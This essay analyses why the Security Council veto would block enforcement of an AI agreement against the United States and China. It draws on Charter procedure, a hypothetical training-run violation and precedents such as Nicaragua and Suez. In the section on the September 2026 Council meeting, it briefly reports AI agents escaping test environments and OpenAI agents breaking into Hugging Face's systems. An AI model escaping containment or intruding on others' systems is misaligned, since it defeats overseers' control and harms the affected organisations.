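# The Security Council veto and the enforcement of AI agreements against the United States and China

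## The Security Council, the veto and the two leading AI powers

The Security Council is the United Nations organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Since 2023 various people have proposed an international agency for artificial intelligence that would check whether states keep to an AI agreement and report serious violations to the Council. No such agency exists. Relying on the Council is a problem because the United States and China, which lead the world in building the most capable AI systems, can each block its action with a veto.

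Treaty drafters turn to the Security Council because its decisions are binding, whereas the General Assembly can only make recommendations on most matters. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, including those they dislike and had no vote on. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. To use them, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so in practice the Council's members decide what counts. The Council can then order every state to cut trade, financial, transport or diplomatic links with the offender, and can authorise military force if it judges such sanctions inadequate. An AI agreement that relies on the Council therefore needs no penalties of its own, and the Council could in principle act even against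 a state that never signed it.

A permanent member can veto any non-procedural Council decision by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members vote in favour. It does not have to give a reason, and it can vote on Chapter VII decisions even when it is the state accused of breaking the agreement.

### The nuclear model

The procedure that AI proposals borrow comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, a case moves as follows:

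1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board, on which 35 states sit, decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If it finds that it has, it calls on the state to put matters right at once.
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, to the General Assembly and to the Security Council. This report is the referral.
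4. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The agency may also suspend the state's rights of membership.

No member of the Board has a veto, so a majority can find against any state. But the agency itself can impose only light penalties, and these hurt only a state that wants its help. Heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council or from governments acting on their own.

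Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at the American AI company OpenAI, wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some later proposals would also copy the IAEA's enforcement procedure, in which inspectors report to a governing board that refers serious violations to the Security Council.

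An AI agreement that copied the IAEA's system would have its most important inspections in the United States and China, which can both veto penalties in the Security Council. The IAEA's inspectors were never mainly there to catch states with a veto. Most of their inspections serve the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Council. The treaty lets these states keep their weapons for the time being, and they accept inspections only under voluntary agreements from which they can exclude military sites.

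### Who builds frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credited American institutions with 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese institutions with 15 and all of Europe with three. These figures do not measure how good each model is, and they exclude models released in 2025 and 2026.

Computing power is a better guide to who could break an agreement, because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips running together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) presents a dataset of the world's large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. Britain, France and Russia shared the remaining 10% or so with Japan, Germany, the Gulf states and the rest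 of the world.

These percentages are rough because the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity, and owners do not always disclose what they have. The dataset also sorts clusters by location, but Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, so China's share by use may have been higher than its share by location. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers. The split between the two countries hardly matters to the argument about the veto, as long as together they hold most of the total.

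Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as the two dominant players in AI development. Observers disagree about how far apart they are. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country led "by a lot". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, agrees that the United States is ahead but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

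### The objection

Put together, the law and the figures give a short argument against relying on referral:

1. Under the proposed scheme, only the Security Council can impose heavy penalties on a state that breaks the AI agreement.
2. A permanent member can veto any such penalty against itself.
3. The United States and China are permanent members.
4. The United States and China are the states most able to build frontier AI, so the most dangerous violations would probably be theirs.
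5. Therefore the scheme cannot impose heavy penalties for the violations that are probably the most dangerous.

Few people have made this argument about AI at length. The complaint about the Council in general is as old as the Council, so writers on AI may think it too obvious to spell out. Allison Pytlak, in a commentary for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that UN members are divided on the related question of whether the Council should have any role in AI governance, but she does not discuss the veto.

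The two steps about who holds a veto and what it blocks are settled law. The claim that most dangerous violations would be American or Chinese depends on facts that could change, for instance if training became cheap enough for many states or private groups to do it. The claim that heavy penalties must come from the Council is the easiest to dispute, because the drafters could write other penalties into the agreement. Governments can also restrict trade in chips without the Council's approval, as the United States already does.

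The conclusion concerns only penalties. A finding by an agency's board might still embarrass a permanent member or give other governments grounds to act, and more than 180 UN members have no veto.

### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Council held no formal meeting on AI until July 2023, when the United Kingdom convened one, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement undertaking to keep the implications of AI for the Council's mandate under review. As Pytlak points out, they took no direct position on how to govern AI. France was the only permanent member among them.

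France also convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, during its month as Council president. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Security Council Report for the claim that this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting followed a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman and the chief executives of Hugging Face and Anthropic, another American developer, briefed the ambassadors. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also briefed them and said that "the dangers are real and imminent".

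Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to describing what an agency would do. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he asked for an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. The British and French foreign ministers were sympathetic to regulation. Ed Miliband of Britain said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and Jean-Noël Barrot of France called for an international framework.

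The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. (The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general.) He did not object to governments talking to each other, as long as the talks did not turn into global governance. He thought each country should make its own rules and saw no reason to pause or constrain development through new international bodies.

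Kratsios rejected the agreement itself, which goes further than threatening a veto. A government that plans to use its veto can still join an agreement, let inspectors in and rely on its vote if things go badly. The United States is one of the two states the treaty most needs, and it has turned the treaty down in advance, so an enforcement clause drafted in late 2026 would matter only if Washington changed its mind.

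China sounded more willing. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also objected to countries forming technological cliques and attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* describes the attack as an apparent reference to the United States.

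It is unclear how much Beijing would accept. At a further Council debate on 24 November, Fu urged support for the UN as the main channel for governing technology. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and against using technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China could keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres and veto sanctions against itself without contradicting any of these positions. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further at the same debate, calling for common methods to verify risks and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight".

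### The US-China dialogue

Two days after Kratsios spoke, Washington announced an arrangement with Beijing. In a fact sheet of 25 September, issued after President Xi Jinping's visit, the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. It also promised a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel but kept the name "AI Dialogue". Its spokesman called the talks an "important pathway" and repeated that the UN should have the central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports.

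Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not list that subject. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), as of 17 November neither government had yet said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, and they had announced no separate date for the talks.

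Even a working channel would only let one government warn the other, which falls short of enforcement. Nothing the two governments have published gives an outsider the right to check a warning or sets a limit on AI development that either side could be found to have crossed, so there would be no violation to refer to anybody. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. McGuire thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

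Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. That understanding covers the use of AI in war but not the building of frontier models. It also rests on Bessent's word, since it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

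## What happens to a complaint against the United States or China, step by step

The veto applies to only some stages of a complaint. The hypothetical case below shows which ones, from the inspectors' visit to the possible use of force.

### The test case

Suppose an AI agreement is in force and all five permanent members have joined it. It sets a fixed cap on the computing a developer may use to train a single model. An agency modelled on the IAEA inspects the large data centres. Like the IAEA, it has a 35-member board on which no member has a veto.

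In a hypothetical case, inspectors visit a data centre in Texas and find that an American company has already used four times the permitted computing on one model, in a run that is still going. The company shows them a letter in which the US government approved the run on national security grounds. In a second version, the data centre is in Inner Mongolia, the company is Chinese and the letter comes from the Chinese government. That approval makes the breach the government's own. Without it, the government might shut the run down itself, and there would be no need to involve the Security Council.

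People have proposed schemes much like this one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes extra inspections for any training run above an agreed threshold and would send serious or repeated violations to a multilateral enforcement body.

| Step | Vote needed | Can the accused state stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's board finds a violation | Majority of the board | No, unless the agreement gives it a veto |
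| The board reports to the Council | None in the Council | No |
| The Council puts the report on its agenda | Nine of fifteen | No |
| The Council investigates (Article 34) | Nine, with no permanent member against | On paper no, in practice yes |
| The Council finds a threat to the peace (Article 39) | Nine, with no permanent member against | Yes |
| The Council calls for a temporary halt (Article 40) | Nine, with no permanent member against | Yes |
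| The Council imposes sanctions (Article 41) | Nine, with no permanent member against | Yes |
| The Council authorises force (Article 42) | Nine, with no permanent member against | Yes |

### The finding and the report

If every member of the board votes, 18 votes are enough to find against the United States. The United States can lobby, dispute the inspectors' calculations and refuse their next visit, but it has only one vote.

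Whether a complaint reaches the Security Council depends on how the drafters set up the agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives every member of its Executive Council a veto over the decisions of the treaty's technical body. The Executive Council also approves challenge inspections (visits to a site that another party suspects). If the United States and China both sat on it, either could block the complaint before it reached the Security Council. The draft's commentary reasonably observes that permanent members will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. But drafters who secure their membership this way give them a second veto, inside the agency, that can block even a finding of fact.

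The board can send its report to the Council without a Council vote. If the board were too afraid to report, any government could still write to the Council itself. Article 35 of the United Nations Charter lets every UN member bring a dispute to the attention of the Council or the General Assembly, and neither the United States nor China can prevent that.

### Getting a meeting

A letter does not oblige the Council to discuss anything. The Council opens each formal meeting by adopting an agenda, and a member that wants to prevent the discussion objects at that point. If the objection stands, the Council holds a procedural vote, in which nine votes are enough to adopt the agenda and no member has a veto.

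Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, list 32 procedural votes up to August 2025, of which 19 were about adopting the agenda. China or Russia objected to the meeting in 11 of those 19 cases, and it went ahead in ten. The United States objected in four cases, usually alongside European allies, and none of the four meetings went ahead as proposed. (The other four votes were Russian protests over an earlier decision, and everybody voted in favour.)

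On this record, China would probably fail to keep its training run off the agenda, while the United States would have a fair chance. The sample is small, though, and two of the American objections were only to wording or timing. The United States also won against Russian requests that few other governments supported. When Russia asked in March 2024 to discuss NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia 25 years earlier, twelve members abstained. An independent agency's finding about a violation still in progress should attract more votes. The United States also can't be sure of European support. In February 2025, France, Britain, Denmark and Greece tried to postpone a vote on an American draft about Ukraine.

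A permanent place for AI on the agenda would be harder to get. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, argues that a new agenda item or a dedicated body would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists. Russia has long maintained that Council work on AI duplicates efforts elsewhere, according to the Stimson Center. But the test case does not need a new item, because the Council can meet under a general heading such as "threats to international peace and security", as it did in January 2022 over the Russian troops on Ukraine's border.

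An invitation to speak also needs nine votes if it is put to a vote. The accused state would rather argue with other ambassadors than with the agency's chief inspector, so a vote on inviting the inspector is likely. In 2018, a proposal to have the UN's human rights chief brief the Council on Syria got eight votes, one too few. He gave the briefing immediately afterwards at an informal meeting, where the Council holds no procedural votes.

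So the inspectors can probably get their evidence heard in public, and the American or Chinese ambassador would have to answer it or be seen not answering, but the training run would continue in the meantime.

### The investigation and the duty to abstain

The Council may investigate a dispute under Article 34, which is in Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Members treat a decision to investigate as substantive, so the veto applies. However, Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which should prevent the United States from vetoing an investigation of itself.

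The duty to abstain does not extend to Chapter VII. This was a compromise between the American and British negotiators, who thought a state should not judge its own case even when the Council was considering enforcement, and the Soviet Union, which wanted no limit on the veto.

Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) sets out when the duty to abstain applies. The decision must be substantive and fall under Chapter VI (or Article 52(3), on regional settlements), there must be a dispute, and the member must be a party to it. A lawyer for the accused state could contest most of these conditions. Washington might argue that the agency had reported a "situation" and not a dispute, or that its only dispute was with an agency and not with a state. A drafter can partly close these gaps by having a named government join the agency in bringing the complaint, and by citing Chapter VI in the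 draft resolution.

Even if China abstained in a dispute about a data centre in Inner Mongolia, Russia could veto the investigation on China's behalf, because Russia would not be a party to the dispute. Council members have discussed extending the duty to abstain to states that give a party substantial support, but they have not made this a practice.

Council members stopped observing the duty to abstain long ago. Security Council Report counts six members that ever abstained in recognition of it, the last being Argentina in June 1960. Britain and France were the only permanent members among the six, and both abstained in the 1940s. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* calls the duty "obligatory in theory but voluntary in practice". *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) reports that when Russia vetoed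 a draft resolution on Crimea in March 2014, no Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain.

Security Council Report concluded that the practice seemed to have vanished by tacit agreement. That is probably too strong if it means that UN members have agreed to drop the rule, because some governments have kept objecting. Australia raised the rule at a Council debate later in 2014, and Ukraine told the Council in 2016 that neglecting it was a disgrace. The rule is probably still law, but nobody has a reliable way to apply it to a permanent member that refuses to follow it.

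The difficulty is that the Council itself must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it, as the International Court of Justice (the World Court) said in 1971. If the United States contested that determination, the Council would have to vote on it, and somebody would then ask whether that vote was procedural. By old practice, the veto applies to that question too, so a permanent member can veto the claim that a proposal is procedural and then veto the proposal itself. Diplomats call this the double veto.

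Governments have argued about the meaning of "procedural" since the Council's first meeting. The Soviet Union wanted the Council's rules to define it, while the Western states preferred to decide case by case, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website that updates Sievers and Daws's handbook. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list of matters the Council should treat as procedural. That list included setting up any subsidiary body the Council needs for its work, according to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024). In practice, the Council came to accept a list that covers agendas, invitations, adjournments and similar matters, but not subsidiary bodies.

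That omission matters because a committee of inquiry is a subsidiary body. In 1959 the Council set up a subcommittee to look into events in Laos, and its president ruled, over the Soviet Union's objection, that the decision was procedural. Because of that case, Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Is the process for recommending an SG a "procedural" or a "substantive" question?*, think it uncertain whether the double veto is still valid. Nine members and a president willing to make the same ruling could try to set up an inquiry into the Texas data centre. They would probably fail, because the other four permanent members would weaken their own vetoes by supporting this.

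A competent AI agency would make much of this unnecessary. Its inspectors would already have been to Texas, so the Council could discuss their report without ordering another investigation.

### Threats to the peace, sanctions and force

Anything stronger needs Chapter VII, under which the accused state votes on its own case. The first vote is on whether there is a threat to the peace under Article 39. A training run would be an unusual basis for that finding, since it attacks nobody and crosses no border. The sponsors would have to argue that the finished model might help people build weapons or might escape its developers' control. Other governments could reasonably doubt that forecast even if they accepted every figure in the inspectors' report. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes the question of how AI bears on Article 39 as underdeveloped.

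The agreement could declare that any breach of the cap threatens international peace. The sponsors could then quote that declaration, and a government that had signed the agreement would look foolish arguing the opposite. But the declaration would not bind the Council or remove any permanent member's veto.

Before deciding on sanctions, the Council can use Article 40 to call on the parties to accept provisional measures, such as a pause in the training run while they argue about the facts. This may be its most useful power in this case, because the run could otherwise finish during the debate and produce a trained model. But Article 40 is also in Chapter VII, so the accused state can veto the request for a pause as easily as it can veto sanctions.

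Under Article 41 the Council could order all states to stop selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to the accused state, or to cut trade with it altogether. The United States or China could block such an order with a single vote. The veto makes the most practical difference at this step, because other countries supply things that both American and Chinese developers need.

The veto matters less for force under Article 42. UN members were meant to promise troops to the Council through special agreements under Article 43, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) points out that governments have never concluded one. The Council therefore has to rely on volunteers. Even if the United States and China had no veto, their nuclear weapons would protect them, and no government is likely to volunteer for a war with either country over a data centre.

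### Counting the votes

A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. The Council lets a permanent member abstain without blocking a decision, although Article 27(3) requires the nine to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

| For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
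| 14 | 1, a permanent member | 0 | Fails because of the veto |
| 14 | 1, an elected member | 0 | Passes |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | Passes, even if the accused state is one of the six |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | Fails, although nobody vetoed it |
| 8 | 1, a permanent member | 6 | Fails, and does not count as a veto |

Permanent members sometimes abstain on texts they dislike. Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 even though France was the only one of the five to vote for it. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, past practice and the 1971 opinion establish that a resolution could pass with none of the five in favour, if nine of the ten elected members voted for it.

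A drafter might overlook the table's last row. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft won the nine votes it needed. If the United States persuades six other members to abstain, the draft gets at most eight votes and the American "no" is not recorded as a veto. China could do the same with Russia and five elected members. An accused state would usually prefer to win this way, since it could claim that the Council had not been convinced.

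### Drafts that never reach a vote

Most governments would not get as far as a vote count. Suppose a group of elected members drafts a resolution calling on the United States to halt the Texas run. They show it to the other members in private, and the American ambassador says she will veto anything that mentions Chapter VII. The sponsors can weaken the text to an expression of concern, give up, or insist on a vote they know they will lose.

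Sponsors sometimes drop a draft that is sure to be vetoed. Voting on it would change nothing on the ground and would force other members to take sides against a powerful government, which they may resent. In 2017 Bolivia deplored a draft on chemical weapons in Syria because its sponsors had put it forward knowing that Russia would veto it.

Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN, called this the "hidden veto". It counted only 17 vetoes between January 1990 and March 2004 but argued that permanent members still got their way through warnings in closed consultations. According to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*, governments usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass, so abandoned drafts rarely leave a public record. A tally of vetoes therefore understates the veto's effect by an unknown amount. After a violation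 of an AI agreement, the public record might show only one tense meeting.

Sometimes sponsors do insist on a vote, to show support for a cause and to get each government's position on the record. In an AI case they would have another reason, because a veto can help them in the General Assembly.

### Uniting for Peace

In November 1950 the General Assembly adopted resolution 377 A, known as Uniting for Peace. Under the resolution, the Assembly can take up a matter itself when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. If the Assembly is not in session, it can hold an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request.

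Nine Council members can make that request, and so can a majority of the UN's 193 members. A request from the Council is an accepted procedural matter, so the accused state cannot veto it. In the Assembly, the accused state has one vote, like every other member. Under Article 18 of the Charter, a recommendation on peace and security needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. That is 129 votes if every member votes for or against, and fewer if some abstain.

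With those votes the Assembly could condemn the training run, ask Washington to stop it and recommend that other states withhold chips, but none of this would be binding. A government that already wanted to restrict trade with the United States could use the vote to justify doing so, but any that wanted to keep selling could ignore it. The 1950 resolution also allows the Assembly to recommend force, but only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a training run is at most a threat to the peace.

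The one legal obstacle is Article 12, which bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is exercising its functions over it. The Assembly has read this rule loosely for decades, and the World Court accepted its practice in 2004. Still, the accused state's diplomats would surely argue that the Council was still dealing with the matter. The sponsors could answer that argument more easily if their draft had been vetoed than if they had dropped it after a private warning.

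### The debate after a veto

Since April 2022, General Assembly resolution 76/262 has required the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of a permanent member's veto. Nobody has to request the debate, and the accused state cannot block it. The resolution also invites the Council to send the Assembly a special report at least 72 hours before the debate. The requirement does not apply if the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation.

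The resolution does not require the vetoing government to explain itself, and it leaves the veto in force. Members may propose a recommendation, but the Assembly does not have to adopt anything.

The accused state can also avoid the debate, because only a veto it actually casts triggers the procedure. A private threat to veto does not count, and neither does a vote against a draft that gets fewer than nine votes in favor. Sponsors who want the debate therefore need nine firm votes before they put the draft to a vote.

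### Going to the World Court

The Court can give binding judgments only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The AI agreement would therefore need a clause that sends disputes about the cap to the Court, but both governments have often refused such clauses or opted out of them.

Suppose they accepted this one and Japan sues the United States over the Texas run. A full case takes years, and by then the company would have finished training its model and probably replaced it. The Court can order provisional measures within weeks, and it held in 2001 that such orders are binding. An order to pause the run would therefore come early enough to be useful, but the Court has no means of making the United States obey it.

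Article 94 of the United Nations Charter requires every UN member to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the losing state does not comply, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which can recommend or decide on measures to enforce the judgment but does not have to do either. If the Council holds a vote, the United States or China can veto the measures, as the United States did in 1986 after losing a case to Nicaragua.

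The duty to abstain probably would not help Japan. It covers only decisions under Chapter VI and Article 52(3), and Article 94 is in Chapter XIV. Japan could ask for only a recommendation and present it as peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but it would then rely on a rule that no permanent member has followed since the 1940s.

Even so, Japan would have a ruling from judges whose authority the United States had accepted in advance. U.S. officials could no longer plausibly say that the cap was ambiguous or that the inspectors had misread the agreement, and other governments could more easily justify their own trade penalties.

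## What happened when permanent members were accused

The closest precedent for Japan's hypothetical lawsuit is the case Nicaragua won against the United States at the World Court in June 1986. The Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming, training and paying the contras, a rebel army fighting Nicaragua's government, and by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. It ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation.

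In January 1985 the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice, and that October it gave notice that it would no longer accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives approved another $100 million for the contras.

Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council, and five elected members put forward a draft resolution asking for compliance. The United States vetoed it on 31 July. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) records eleven votes in favour, with Britain, France and Thailand abstaining. Nicaragua tried again in October. The new draft called for "full and immediate compliance" and noted that the United States was still financing military activities against Nicaragua. The United States vetoed that too, and the same three countries abstained.

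Neither draft that the United States blocked proposed sanctions; they only asked it to obey the court. The General Assembly made the same request in November by 94 votes to 3, and the United States ignored it. Congress ended military aid to the contras in February 1988, but the Iran-Contra scandal and a peace plan among the Central American governments explain that better than the judgment does. Nicaragua never received compensation, and a new government on better terms with Washington dropped the claim in 1991.

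A court ruling might help other governments justify trade penalties against a state that breaks an AI agreement, but no American ally imposed them on the United States over Nicaragua. Britain and France did not vote for the Security Council draft resolutions on the case.

### Suez and Hungary

Thirty years earlier Britain and France had vetoed drafts about their own conduct but still had to back down. On 29 October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal after Egypt nationalised it. The next day Britain and France demanded that Egypt let their troops into Port Said, Ismailia and Suez. They gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to accept their terms and threatened to intervene by force if the two countries did not comply, according to a United Nations summary of the Council's debate.

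The United States proposed a draft resolution calling for Israel to withdraw and other states to keep out of the fighting. The roll-call in the United Nations' *Lettre du 28 octobre 1956 adressée au Président du Conseil de sécurité* (1956) shows that seven of the Council's eleven members voted for it, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain and France vetoed it, along with a second draft calling for a ceasefire. On 31 October the UN Security Council's *Resolution 119* (1956) sent the matter to an emergency session of the General Assembly. Britain and France voted against the resolution but could not veto it because the decision was procedural. The Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5, and British and French troops landed in Egypt three days later.

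Britain and France stopped fighting in Egypt after about a day and a half. Investors had been selling the pound, and the Bank of England was spending its dollar reserves to hold the exchange rate. Britain needed to borrow from the International Monetary Fund, and the United States would not support the loan until Britain agreed to leave Egypt. The United States also held back emergency oil supplies while the canal was blocked. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the Fund approved a package of about $1.3 billion. The last British and French troops left before Christmas.

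American financial pressure was one of several reasons Britain and France withdrew. The British public was divided over the war, the Soviet Union had made threats, and the General Assembly had created a peacekeeping force that could take over British and French positions. But without the run on the pound, the two countries could probably have stayed longer.

The Soviet Union was crushing an uprising in Hungary in the same week. On 4 November it vetoed an American draft resolution calling on it to withdraw its troops, and the Council sent that matter to the Assembly too. The Assembly told the Soviet Union to leave, but Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991.

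The Suez and Hungarian crises of 1956 come close to a controlled comparison. In both, within the same few days, an accused member vetoed a Security Council resolution and the General Assembly met in emergency session and voted against the accused by a large majority. Britain gave way because it needed dollars that the United States could withhold. No government had similar leverage over the Soviet Union.

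Nuclear weapons alone don't explain the difference, because Britain had them too. They protected Britain from invasion but didn't protect its currency.

### Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day the Council voted on a draft resolution demanding immediate and complete withdrawal. Russia vetoed it, while eleven members voted in favour and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The Council then called an emergency session of the General Assembly by a procedural vote, and on 2 March the Assembly demanded withdrawal by 141 votes to 5. Two weeks later the World Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued the war.

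In September 2022 Russia held what it called referendums in four occupied regions of Ukraine. On 30 September, the day President Vladimir Putin signed treaties annexing the regions, the Security Council voted on a draft resolution declaring the referendums invalid. Ten members voted for it, Brazil, China, Gabon and India abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly rejected the annexation in October by 143 votes to 5, after Russia had ratified the treaties.

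The sanctions that Western governments imposed without the Council did harm Russia. But because of the two vetoes, the Charter did not oblige any country to join those sanctions.

### Two arms-control complaints

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors of its own, but it contains a referral clause much like those proposed for AI agreements. Under Article VI, a state that thinks another has broken the treaty can send a complaint and its evidence to the Security Council, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

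Russia invoked Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention in October 2022, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it. Russia's draft resolution would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The American vote was not a veto, because the draft fell seven votes short of the nine it needed to pass. The United States continued to support the laboratories.

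The complaint failed mainly because hardly anyone believed it. The accusation came from a rival government that was at war with one of the accused, and no neutral inspector had found evidence to support it. The elected members would find it much harder to abstain if an AI agency had made the finding. A resolution based on that finding might well get nine votes, and the accused state would then need its veto to block it.

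The United States escaped another draft in a similar way in 2026, after it and Israel had gone to war with Iran. A Russian text on the fighting got four votes in favor, two against and nine abstentions, including Britain and France. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* calls the result a veto, but four votes were too few to pass the resolution anyway.

In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania took the seats it was competing for. The council's 41 members serve two-year terms, and none has a veto. Western governments had accused Russia of using Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020.

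No state could veto that result, because it was an election. Losing the seat was also a mild penalty. The members voted by secret ballot and did not find that Russia had broken the treaty, and many probably voted against Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia complained but stayed in the treaty. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, on the battlefield in Ukraine, which Russia denied. If the accusation is true, losing the seat had not deterred Russia.

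An AI agency could build in the same penalty by electing its whole board. The IAEA would be a poor model because its Statute reserves board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would guarantee seats to the United States and China however they behaved.

### How often permanent members veto drafts about themselves

These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. The list of vetoes gives a rough idea of how common such cases are. The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, leaves out some vetoed amendments. SCProcedure includes them and counts 264 vetoed proposals up to September 2025. Sixty of these concerned applications to join the UN and two concerned the choice of Secretary-General, which leaves 202 on peace and security.

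Going by the subjects in the table, 33 of the proposals dealt with something the vetoing state's own government or armed forces had done. Where several permanent members vetoed a proposal together, it is counted under the one whose conduct was at issue.

| Vetoing state | Proposals about its own conduct | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 16 | Czechoslovakia, Berlin, Hungary, Afghanistan, Georgia, Ukraine |
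| United States | 13 | Nicaragua, Grenada, Libya, Panama |
| Britain or France | 4 | Suez, Comoros, the Falklands |
| China | 0 | None |

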